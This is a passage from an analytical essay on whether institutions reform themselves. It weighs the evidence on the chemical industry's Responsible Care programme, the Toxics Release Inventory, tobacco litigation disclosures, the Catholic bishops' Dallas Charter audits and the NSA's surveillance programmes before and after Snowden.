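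Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation of firms' annual changes was about 0.4. The gap was small and may reflect lasting differences between the two groups of firms. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the estimate was no longer statistically significant, but this test was weak because few firms joined or left after 1990. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions that they had not led.

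Self-selection makes all such comparisons difficult. If firms that struggle to cut pollution join for the good publicity, members will look bad even if the programme helps them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, which would bring a Dow plant in Louisiana into the programme although nothing had changed there.

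Using this method on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of progress. The earlier version of the study, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no statistically significant difference on average. The size of the increase is therefore doubtful, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

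In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on accidents. They counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of them, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for self-selection, they estimated that the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 members' plants, a cut of 69 per cent.

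That estimate looks too high. It implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The estimate is also significant only at the 10 per cent level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, they found a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented accidents, but perhaps far fewer than the larger figure suggests.

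Responsible Care could have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents saves a company insurance and liability costs, and that managers can prevent many of them by paying closer attention. Workers also have an interest in not getting hurt. Cutting toxic pollution usually requires new equipment, and because several of the chemicals were unregulated, a company might gain nothing from cutting them. Responsible Care seems to have worked where companies already had their own reasons to act.

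Outsiders still rewarded membership, even though it was close to symbolic compliance, at least on pollution. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others once the programme existed. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned government inspections than non-members.

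The industry eventually redesigned the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its spokesman responded to King and Lenox's research by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. Outside certification of members became compulsory in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Certification might still have reduced pollution, which the study did not test.

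### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress responded to Bhopal sooner than the industry did. A 1986 law required manufacturing plants that used more than a threshold amount of any listed chemical to report their releases every year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law did not limit releases, but it penalised plants that failed to report them. Fines could reach $27,500 a day for each violation, and in the first five years the EPA carried out over 3,200 inspections and fined 683 facilities (Currie and Schmieder, 2008, *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*).

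Reported releases fell by 45 per cent between 1988 and 1995. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, call this a regulatory success and credit public pressure on the worst polluters. But nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so they may already have been falling. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that oil refineries became much cleaner, but largely as a by-product of conventional limits on other air pollutants. She thought the inventory most likely helped by giving state and local governments the data to write stricter rules.

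Firms may also have changed their reporting more than their emissions. A plant that drops just below the threshold for a chemical can stop reporting it, and then appears to have cut its releases to nothing. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, calculated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that companies reported. They also found that the reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of real measurements in which 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. Plants were probably not estimating those two chemicals accurately.

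The figures did reflect real releases, though. Currie and Schmieder cite an audit of plants with large changes, in which changes in operations and production explained over 90 per cent of the reductions. Some of that may have been lower output. Their own results are better evidence. When reported releases in a county rose, babies there tended to be born earlier and lighter, and more of them died, which would be hard to explain if companies had invented the numbers.

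Publicity also worked better on some plants than on others. Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell's *Toxics Release Inventory* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes research on how plants responded when the government added chemicals to the list. In areas with few other plants, large plants did worse afterwards than small ones, perhaps because a dominant local company can ignore its neighbours.

The inventory has lasted. In December 2006 the EPA allowed more firms to file a shorter, less detailed form. GAO, Congress's audit office, criticised the change in 2007, and Congress reversed it in 2009. The inventory was still running when the EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reported that releases fell 21 per cent between 2014 and 2023.

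### Why the nuclear programme was stronger

INPO's inspectors observed the work directly, while chemical companies assessed their own. A bad INPO rating could also embarrass a chief executive in front of peers, raise the company's insurance premiums and, at worst, draw the attention of a regulator that could close the plant. King and Lenox add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not answer to it. The penalties were probably the most important of these differences, because Peach Bottom stayed badly run under inspection alone and certification did not measurably reduce chemical accidents.

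Nuclear operators feared another accident, which they could not have hidden, whereas chemical companies mainly feared for their reputation. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect an industry's reputation by changing public opinion, even if its members' emissions stay the same.

INPO kept its findings secret and Responsible Care's early self-assessments went only to the association, so public openness did not distinguish the two programmes. Researchers could show that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution, but only because both members and non-members had to publish their emissions in the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no comparable public record of INPO's inspections, so the evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution.

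## 1994–2026: tobacco companies and the Catholic Church

Outsiders saw tobacco companies' research and Catholic dioceses' files on priests only after an insider leaked them or a court forced their release. No law required the institutions to disclose these records, unlike the data in the Toxics Release Inventory. In both cases, the records contradicted what the institutions had told the public.

### The Brown and Williamson papers

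Tobacco companies had a long record of promises. In January 1954 they bought space in more than 400 newspapers for a "Frank Statement", pledging to fund research into smoking and cooperate with health officials. They set up a research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, but for decades outsiders had no good way to tell whether its science was independent.

In April 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified to Congress under oath. According to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*, they said they believed that cigarettes were not addictive, that the evidence linking smoking to cancer was inconclusive and that they did not market to children. Less than a month later Stanton Glantz, a medical professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box. He recalled in *Stubbing out the truth* (1996) that it held 4,000 pages of secret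 documents from Brown and Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. The only return address was "Mr Butts", a cartoon character who tries to talk children into smoking. A paralegal who had worked for one of Brown and Williamson's law firms had copied the papers.

*Nicotine and addiction* (1995), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, reported that the papers showed staff at the two companies had studied nicotine's effects between 1962 and 1984 and privately regarded it as addictive. A companion article, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), described how the industry's lawyers helped choose which outside research it paid for. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, Brown and Williamson sued to have the papers removed from the university's library. The company lost in May 1995, and the university put the papers online.

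The leak covered only part of one company's files. Minnesota's attorney general and a health insurer had sued the whole industry in 1994, and their lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages through the court. The companies withheld many documents as confidential legal advice, but the judge ruled that they had abused this privilege and ordered them to hand over about 39,000 of them. Multinational Monitor's *Big Tobacco and the Law* (1998) contrasts the evidence about young smokers with the companies' long-standing claim that they neither marketed to teenagers nor depended on them for future profits. The industry settled in May 1998 for more than $6 billion and agreed to open the Minnesota records to the public.

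### The Master Settlement Agreement

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states, which had sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. The other four states, including Minnesota, had already settled separately. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion over the first 25 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws, a legal database. They also agreed to stop using billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, and accepted limits on sponsorship and lobbying.

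The agreement closed three industry bodies: the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* notes that the companies are barred from ever reviving the Council but can re-form the other two under closer oversight.

This reform was binding. According to R.J. Reynolds' own account, *Responsible Marketing*, state courts and attorneys general enforce the terms and can impose injunctions and civil penalties. But the settlement also contained softer duties. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Summary of Key Points in the Master Settlement Agreement* says companies must write corporate principles on youth smoking, name an executive to look for ways to reduce it, and encourage employees to suggest more. A company could do all of that without reducing youth smoking,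 and its compliance was harder for the public to check than the removal of its billboards.

The agreement did not tell the states how to spend the money, and The U.S. Tobacco Atlas' *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998* describes wide variation in how they spent it. The annual payments fall when cigarette sales fall, so the officials who police the companies also have a financial interest in cigarette sales.

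### Seventeen years to a shop sign

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime. In August 2006, after a long trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had carried out, and were still carrying out, "a massive 50-year scheme to defraud the public" (quoted by Tobacco Stops With Me, an anti-smoking campaign). She ordered them to publish corrective statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, how companies designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and second-hand smoke.

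Two weeks later, the companies asked Kessler to let them keep using terms such as "light" and "low tar" outside the United States, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*. She refused in March 2007.

The corrective statements took much longer. Newspapers and television carried them in 2017 and 2018, more than eleven years after the order, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. An appeals court had upheld most of Kessler's judgment but cancelled the order for shop signs, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to reconsider it with "due provision" for the rights of shopkeepers, who had done nothing wrong. The parties settled that dispute in 2022. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, about 195,500 shops displayed the signs from October 2023 to June 2025.

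Some of this delay came from reasonable legal questions, such as what a court can make a shopkeeper display. But the companies also fought over the wording, and in 2015 an appeals court struck out a preamble stating that they had deliberately deceived the public. By the time the signs went up, most people probably already knew that smoking kills. The U.S. Tobacco Atlas' *Advances in Tobacco Control* reviews research on the earlier advertisements and attempts to quit, and concludes that the advertisements' design and content needed improvement.

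### What the archive added

The document archive has probably been more effective than the corrective statements, although it attracted less attention. The settlement required the companies to publish the documents they had disclosed in litigation. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million of them, including records of the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research.

Anyone can use these records to check a company's statement against what its staff wrote at the time, which the public couldn't do when the Frank Statement was published. Much of the government's evidence in the racketeering case came from them. A company can stop funding a youth programme when public attention moves on, but the archive is very hard to withdraw because a university library keeps copies.

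The archive's main weakness is that it mostly holds what companies wrote before they lost in court. Executives who know that strangers may read their memos will presumably write fewer candid ones, as O'Neill warned about publication in general.

The industry continued its conduct in ways the settlement did not cover. According to the Federal Trade Commission, cigarette companies increased their spending on advertising and promotion from $6.7 billion in 1998 to about $15 billion in 2003, mostly by funding price discounts, which the settlement allowed. After Congress banned "light" labels in 2009, manufacturers sold the same brands in colour-coded packs.

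Campaigners also trace youth vaping to the same tactics. Truth Initiative's *The Master Settlement Agreement* cites a settlement in which the e-cigarette maker JUUL agreed to pay $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia. The 1998 agreement restricted particular companies and methods, and JUUL, a newer company with a new product, had not signed it, so its marketing was not a breach. But Altria, the owner of Philip Morris USA, bought 35 per cent of JUUL in 2018.

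### Boston, Dallas and the John Jay study

The *Boston Globe* went to court in 2001 to open the Archdiocese of Boston's files on John Geoghan, a priest whom more than 130 people had accused of abuse. In January 2002 its reporters showed that church leaders had known about him for years and moved him from parish to parish. They soon found that the archdiocese had quietly settled claims against at least 70 other priests. Cardinal Bernard Law, the archbishop, resigned that December.

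The American bishops met in Dallas in June 2002 and adopted the Charter for the Protection of Children and Young People, known as the Dallas Charter. They promised to report allegations to the civil authorities, stop imposing secrecy on victims who settled, and permanently remove a priest from ministry after a single act of abuse. Each diocese also had to check the backgrounds of people who work with children, train them, and set up a review board to advise the bishop on allegations. Most of the board's members had to be lay people whom the diocese did not employ.

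Most of the Charter is a promise that the bishops can revoke. With the Vatican's approval, they turned some of its rules into church law, which a single bishop cannot cancel. But civil courts do not enforce that law, and a review board can only give advice. The Charter's procedures covered priests and deacons but not the bishops who had reassigned them. The Vatican did not issue general rules for investigating bishops over abuse and cover-ups until 2019.

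The bishops also paid John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York to count the abuse since 1950. Staff at dioceses and religious orders filled in the researchers' questionnaires about each accused priest and each accuser from their own records, so the researchers did not open the files themselves. An accounting firm passed on the replies in sealed envelopes so that the researchers could not identify the diocese or the priest. About 97 per cent of dioceses took part.

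The John Jay Report (2004) counted 10,667 people who had accused 4,392 US priests and deacons of sexually abusing them as minors between 1950 and 2002. The accused made up about 4 per cent of the clergy who had served in those years. Dioceses answered the report's survey anonymously, which probably made them more willing to reply but also prevented outsiders from checking a particular diocese's answers against its files.

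### What the auditors can inspect

The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) hires StoneBridge Business Partners to audit compliance with the Charter. The USCCB's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) prints StoneBridge's findings unedited, including a frank section on the limits of the firm's method.

Auditors visit each diocese about once every three years. In 2025 they audited 61 of the 196 dioceses and eparchies (the Eastern Catholic equivalent), 25 of them remotely. Another 133 sent only statistics, and two sent nothing. During an audit, the diocese explains in writing how it complies with each article, and StoneBridge checks the answers by interviewing staff and reading supporting documents.

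A bishop can decline much of this scrutiny. The Charter does not require a diocese to accept an on-site audit, and it took until 2025 for every diocese to have one. Auditors visit parishes and schools, where most contact with children happens, only if the diocese chooses, and 24 of the 61 dioceses did. StoneBridge does not audit the training figures that dioceses report, and it warns that some data are incomplete or inaccurate. Its published method also does not include an independent search of priests' personnel files, the records that exposed the Archdiocese of Boston.

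In 2025 StoneBridge found only one diocese non-compliant, Houma-Thibodaux in Louisiana, because its review board had not met since October 2023. The diocese called a meeting and regained its compliant status. Other weaknesses appeared only in "management letters", which bishops receive on request and which do not affect the audit result. About 27 per cent of audits raised problems such as review boards that did not meet or members unsure of their duties, and about 48 per cent raised problems with training or background checks. A diocese can therefore pass with a review board that barely functions, which is close to the ceremonial inspection that Meyer and Rowan described.

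The Archdiocese of Philadelphia had passed its audits before a grand jury reported in 2011 that as many as 37 accused priests were still in ministry. The archdiocese suspended 21 priests the next month. The chair of its review board then said the board had believed it was seeing every allegation, but church officials had been choosing which ones to send.

### When the abuse happened

Most accusers come forward decades after the abuse, so the date of the abuse is a better guide to how much was happening in a given year than the number of allegations made that year. Dioceses and religious orders judged 16,276 allegations credible between 2004 and 2023, according to *Summary of 20 Years of Data Collected Annually for the CARA Survey* (Wiggins and Gautier, 2025), produced for a Catholic research centre at Georgetown University. The abuse had begun by 1989 in 92 per cent of these allegations,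 and since 2000 in only 3 per cent.

The latest survey, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, shows the same pattern in the 117 allegations that dioceses judged credible that year:

| When the abuse began | Credible allegations |
|---|---|
| Before 1960 | 4 |
| 1960s | 18 |
| 1970s | 40 |
| 1980s | 25 |
| 1990s | 13 |
| 2000s | 0 |
| 2010s | 1 |
| 2020–2025 | 2 |
| Unknown | 14 |

Experts cited in *CARA finds substantial decline in credible allegations against clergy* (La Rosa, 2025) caution that some victims of recent abuse have not yet come forward and that the figures leave out abuse of adults. Still, delayed reporting is unlikely to explain the whole decline. By 2002, people had reported thousands of cases from the 1970s, 20 to 30 years earlier. Abuse from around 2000 is now about as old, but dioceses have received very few credible reports of it.

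Abuse almost certainly declined, but the decline began more than a decade before the bishops adopted the Charter in Dallas, so the Charter cannot have started it. Only 5 per cent of the credible allegations concerned abuse that began in the 1990s. Earlier scandals, warier parents and a shrinking priesthood may all have contributed to the decline. The Charter removed known offenders and may have kept the numbers low.

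Church leaders present the record as a success. In the annual report's preface, Archbishop Paul Coakley, the conference's president, cites more than 2.8 million children trained and 2.3 million clergy, staff and volunteers screened in one year, along with support for 1,481 survivors and their families. Jonathon Wiggins, who helps run the Georgetown survey, told the Catholic Review that the change was "quite amazing" and a "story that doesn't get out". The report also warns that protocols "can become hollow gestures" if people stop paying attention.

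Training and screening totals measure activity, and the yearly count of allegations mostly reflects changes in the law. The chair of the bishops' lay advisory board notes that allegations have fallen by more than 60 per cent since 2021. But about 60 per cent of the 1,070 allegations in the 2025 audit came through lawsuits, compensation schemes and bankruptcies, so the total rises when a state lets people sue over old abuse and falls when the deadline passes. Only 24 of the allegations came from people who were still minors. Dioceses had substantiated 4 of these and were still investigating 13.

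Survivors' groups such as SNAP, the Survivors Network of those Abused by Priests, have long objected that the bishops supply the figures and pay the auditors. They also point out that bishops lobbied against laws that would let more victims sue. There is good evidence from Illinois for the first objection. Before the state's attorney general began investigating in 2018, Illinois dioceses had publicly named 103 abusers. After reading the files, the attorney general named 451 in 2023, although that total included members of religious orders, whom dioceses had often left off their lists.

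The latest survey has similar gaps. Five dioceses and eparchies did not respond, citing bankruptcy, legal proceedings or reorganisation. They included Rockville Centre in New York, which had faced hundreds of claims. Dioceses were also still investigating about half of that year's new allegations. These gaps are unlikely to reverse the long decline, but they make the exact numbers for recent years doubtful. The bishops have asked John Jay College to study credible allegations of abuse since 2010, and the study should help if the researchers can read the files this time.

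### The Pennsylvania grand jury and public confidence

In August 2018 a Pennsylvania grand jury published a 1,300-page report on six dioceses, based on files it had subpoenaed. It found that at least 301 priests had abused more than 1,000 children over several decades and that church leaders had protected many of the priests, according to *Americans’ trust in honesty, ethics of clergy hits all-time low* (2018). Most of the abuse was too old to prosecute, and the grand jury charged only two priests. It acknowledged that the Church had changed substantially since 2002.

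Gallup's *U.S. Catholics' Faith in Clergy Is Shaken* reported that the share of Catholics who rated the clergy's honesty as high fell from 49 per cent in 2017 to 31 per cent in December 2018. The question covered clergy of all faiths, but Gallup thought Catholics were thinking of their own priests (CNN, 2019), which is reasonable. The poll reached only 210 Catholics, with a margin of error of 8 points according to WHDH, a Boston television station, so the fall was real but its size is uncertain. Gallup also linked an earlier drop, between 2014 and 2015, to the John Jay study, which can't be right because the study came out in 2004.

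The grand jury's effect on conduct is harder to see, since reported abuse of current minors was already rare, but its effect on reporting was probably large. Dioceses and religious orders recorded 2,506 credible allegations in 2019, the most in any year of the survey, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Wiggins and Gautier attribute at least part of the rise in the survey's second decade to state investigations, large lawsuits and laws that gave victims more time to sue. The 2019 total alone could therefore be mistaken for a surge in abuse.

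Among Americans as a whole, the damage from 2018 is barely visible against a longer decline in trust. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) shows that confidence in "the church or organized religion" fell from 60 per cent in June 2001 to 45 per cent a year later, after the *Globe*'s reports. It recovered to 53 per cent by 2004 and then fell again. The table shows this confidence alongside the clergy's honesty ratings, which come from Gallup's *December Wave* (2024) and, for 2025, from Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans’ Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* (2026).

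| Year | Confident in the church or organised religion | Rate clergy's honesty as high |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 48% | 56% |
| 2012 | 44% | 52% |
| 2017 | 41% | 42% |
| 2018 | 38% | 37% |
| 2019 | 36% | 40% |
| 2022 | 31% | 34% |
| 2024 | 32% | 30% |
| 2025 | 36% | 27% |
| 2026 | 33% | no December poll yet |

The clergy's rating fell by about two points a year both before and after the grand jury's report. Neither question is about the Catholic Church alone, and Americans have lost confidence in most institutions. The average rating of 11 professions has dropped from about 40 per cent in the early 2000s to 29 per cent, according to Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*. Politics matters too, as 57 per cent of Republicans express confidence in organised religion, compared with 17 per cent of Democrats. But between 2001 and 2026 confidence in religion fell by 27 points,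 more than confidence in any of the 12 other institutions Gallup asked about in both years. The abuse scandals very likely explain some of the difference.

Trust kept falling even as conduct improved, partly because the abuse came to light so late. Most of it happened before 1990, but the public learned of it in 2002, in 2018 and through lawsuits that are still going on. The Evangelist, a Catholic newspaper, mentions an $800 million settlement by the Archdiocese of New York that is too recent to appear in the 2025 accounts. Each case brings old crimes back into the news, and parents who read about them learn little about how safe a parish is today.

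People judged the cover-up as well as the abuse. The bishops apologised in the Charter, but experiments suggest that apologies restore less trust after dishonesty than after incompetence. Catholics who doubted in 2018 that bishops would volunteer damaging facts had good reason to, because the worst facts had again come from files that a grand jury had to subpoena.

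## 2001–2015: secret surveillance and the Snowden reforms

FISA, the 1978 wiretapping law, was probably the strongest reform to follow the Church Committee. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush's administration got around it, first by secretly ignoring it and later by persuading FISA's special court to accept an interpretation of the law that the public didn't know about.

### The 2001 programme

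Soon after the attacks, the White House asked whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, said it could not under its existing powers, then described what it could do with new ones. His answer became the basis of the President's Surveillance Program, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) by the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Bush authorised the programme in October 2001 and renewed it about every 45 days.

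The NSA could now intercept international calls and emails without a warrant if it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. It also collected metadata in bulk, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog. Metadata is information about a communication, such as the phone numbers and length of a call, but not what anyone said.

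A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the legal justification. His supervisor did not know about the programme, and Attorney General John Ashcroft approved it on the day he learned of it. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to protect national security. He did not address a clause in FISA that allows warrantless wiretaps for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to bind presidents in wartime too.

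When other Justice Department lawyers finally read Yoo's work in 2003, they found serious errors of fact and law. Several senior officials nearly resigned in March 2004 over the resulting dispute with the White House. Bush then stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata, but the FISA court allowed it again that July. The department's inspector general concluded that White House secrecy had prevented the department from doing its job. This is further evidence against Lester's view that internal controls stay fairly strong.

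### The *New York Times* report and Section 702

On 16 December 2005, the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was eavesdropping without warrants on up to 500 people inside the United States at any one time (Risen and Lichtblau, 2005). The newspaper had held the story for a year after the White House asked it not to publish. Nearly a dozen current and former officials had talked to the reporters. One official had already complained privately to someone in Congress, without result, and said that "people just looked the other way because they didn't want to know."

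Risen and Lichtblau also reported that after the scandals of the 1970s the NSA had adopted its own rules, which all but ended its domestic spying. The official commission on the 2001 attacks cited the agency for following rules stricter than the law required. The NSA's caution had lasted for decades, but the agency was free to abandon it and did so when the political pressure changed direction.

Bush acknowledged the eavesdropping but not the bulk collection of phone records. His last authorisation expired in February 2007, after the government moved the eavesdropping under FISA court orders. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one, the FISA Amendments Act, in July 2008. The five inspectors general noted that the 2008 act gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than the programme Bush had acknowledged. The first disclosure therefore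 brought the surveillance under a statute and a court but did not reduce it.

The main power in the 2008 law is Section 702, which works as follows:

1. The NSA chooses a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have useful intelligence, and identifies an email address or phone number that the person uses.
2. An American company has to help. Under a programme called Prism, technology companies hand over stored emails and other messages. Under "upstream" collection, telecommunications companies give the NSA access to data crossing the internet's main cables.
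3. The NSA also receives the messages of any American who writes to the target. Officials call this "incidental" collection.
4. Agencies can later search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant, which critics call a "backdoor search".

Unlike in the Megahey case, judges do not approve each target individually under Section 702. Timothy Edgar, a former privacy official in the intelligence agencies and the White House, writes in *Beyond Snowden* (Brookings) that one court order covered more than 100,000 targets.

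### The secret reading of Section 215

The legal basis for collecting phone records developed differently. Before 2001, the FBI could ask the FISA court for records from only four kinds of business, including phone companies and car rental firms, and needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks, extended this to "any tangible things" held by anyone and dropped the need for facts about the individual. In March 2006 Congress tightened the section slightly by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation.

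By then the *Times* report had made the phone companies nervous about the records they were quietly giving the NSA, and *USA Today* was investigating. The companies would be safer if a court compelled them to cooperate, so in May 2006 the government asked the FISA court to order them to hand over nearly all their calling records. It argued that every record was relevant because the NSA could find terrorists' calls only by searching through everyone's.

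Judge Malcolm Howard signed a ten-page order on 24 May, a day after the date on the government's legal argument. He wrote no opinion explaining his reasons, and no judge on the court wrote one about the programme until August 2013. Congress had spent months debating how to renew Section 215, but this use of it never came up in the public debate. The NSA went on collecting the same records without a break.

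By 2013 the system worked like this:

1. Each day the phone companies sent the NSA the numbers, time and length of their customers' calls.
2. The NSA kept the records for five years.
3. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism.
4. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with the suspect number, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with those in turn. Officials called these steps "hops".

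If each phone had 100 contacts and none of them overlapped, one suspect number would lead to just over a million others.

### Why the overseers did not stop it

The government argued in its defence that all three branches had known. Hayden and his successor, with other NSA staff, held about 49 briefings on the 2001 programme for members of Congress and their aides, including 17 briefings before the *Times* story. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody at these briefings suggested stopping the programme. More than a dozen FISA court judges approved the phone-records programme, renewing it about every 90 days. The attorney general had to send the court's significant decisions to four congressional committees.

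Rachel Brand, a member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, added in a dissent from its report that existing oversight had caught and fixed the programme's violations before any leak. Her best evidence comes from January 2009, when Justice Department lawyers discovered that an NSA computer system was automatically checking incoming phone records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which officials had approved under the suspicion rule. The department reported this to the court, and Judge Reggie Walton demanded an explanation. The NSA shut the system down, and its director told the court that no single person had fully understood how the technology worked.

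But sworn statements to the court had been wrong for more than two years, and the judges had no way of finding out for themselves because they heard only from the government. The government's 2006 argument did not mention a separate privacy law that forbids phone companies to share customer records except in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders. The government first raised this problem with the court in late 2008.

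Congress knew less than the number of briefings suggests. Senator John Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney in 2003 with concerns about the warrantless programme but could not make them public. When Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, members outside the intelligence and judiciary committees could not read the government's applications or the court's orders. They could see at most a five-page description with no legal analysis, and their personal staff could not get clearance to help them understand it. The full House did not receive even this description before the 2011 vote.

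In public, officials revealed little. When a senator asked at a hearing in April 2005 whether the NSA could spy on Americans, FBI director Robert Mueller replied that "generally" it could not. The oversight board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman did not take office until a week before the first Snowden story.

Edgar's explanation in *Beyond Snowden* does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. He had campaigned against surveillance at the American Civil Liberties Union before joining the government in 2006. He was surprised by how far the programmes went, and just as surprised by how seriously everyone took the rules. He focused on whether the agencies were following those rules and, he says, missed the broader effect on privacy. Brand's example fits this account. Overseers could correct a breach of the rules, but those who objected to the rules themselves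 could not tell the people whose records the NSA was collecting.

### What Snowden disclosed

The *Guardian* published the first story from Edward Snowden's documents on 5 June 2013. It reported that the NSA was collecting millions of Americans' phone records, and stories about Prism followed within days. Later reports covered upstream collection and the monitoring of 35 world leaders' phones, including German chancellor Angela Merkel's. Snowden identified himself from a hotel in Hong Kong and said the public should decide whether the programmes were right. The government confirmed the two main programmes and charged him with serious crimes.

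President Barack Obama appointed five outside experts to review the NSA's work. One of them, the law professor Geoffrey Stone, was sceptical at first but became persuaded that the agency's staff were deeply committed to the law. He blamed presidents, Congress and the courts for the programmes.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had access to classified documents when it reported on the phone records in January 2014. A majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, for four reasons:

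- The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Everyone's records could be "relevant" only if the word had almost no limits.
- The orders demanded new records every day, though the law covered records a business already had.
- The law let the FBI obtain records, not the NSA.

The board also found that the programme had shown "minimal value". The phone records had mostly duplicated the FBI's own work, and the board could not identify any threat to the United States in which they had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

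Brand thought this was the wrong test for a preventive tool, which might prove useful only against the next large plot. Robert Litt, the chief lawyer for the director of national intelligence, similarly compared the programme to an insurance policy. The argument is reasonable in principle, but it could justify almost any programme, and it does not explain why the government needed to collect records that the FBI could usually get by other means.

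Brand also pointed out that many judges had accepted the government's reading of the law. That reading had stood for seven years in a closed court before people outside could challenge it. In December 2013 one federal judge upheld the programme and another found it probably unconstitutional. In May 2015, less than two years after outside challenges became possible, a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful. In a later report the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board observed that the government's reading came under wider scrutiny once the public knew about the programme.

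### Declassification and "IC on the Record"

The intelligence agencies began releasing documents in the summer of 2013 and set up a public website, IC on the Record ("IC" stands for intelligence community). By February 2015 they had released thousands of pages of court filings, opinions and compliance reports (Litt, 2015, *U.S. Intelligence Community Surveillance One Year After President Obama's Address*). They also began publishing yearly statistics, whereas before 2013 even the number of people under court-ordered surveillance was secret.

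Outsiders could now read some original records, which is more than most reforms in secretive institutions achieve, but the agencies chose which records to release. In early 2014 the oversight board noted that nearly all the official releases concerned programmes that had already leaked.

Aftergood (2014), in *ODNI Rethinks Secrecy and Openness in Intelligence*, also warned that the agencies could reverse the policy whenever they liked, and gave a precedent. In 1997 the CIA's director, George Tenet, released the total intelligence budget after deciding he could not honestly swear that publishing it would cause serious damage. Two years later, in another lawsuit, he swore that publishing the new total could damage national security.

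Some secrets still came out only under legal pressure. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) appeared in a less redacted version in January 2016, in connection with a lawsuit by the *New York Times*.

### Presidential Policy Directive 28

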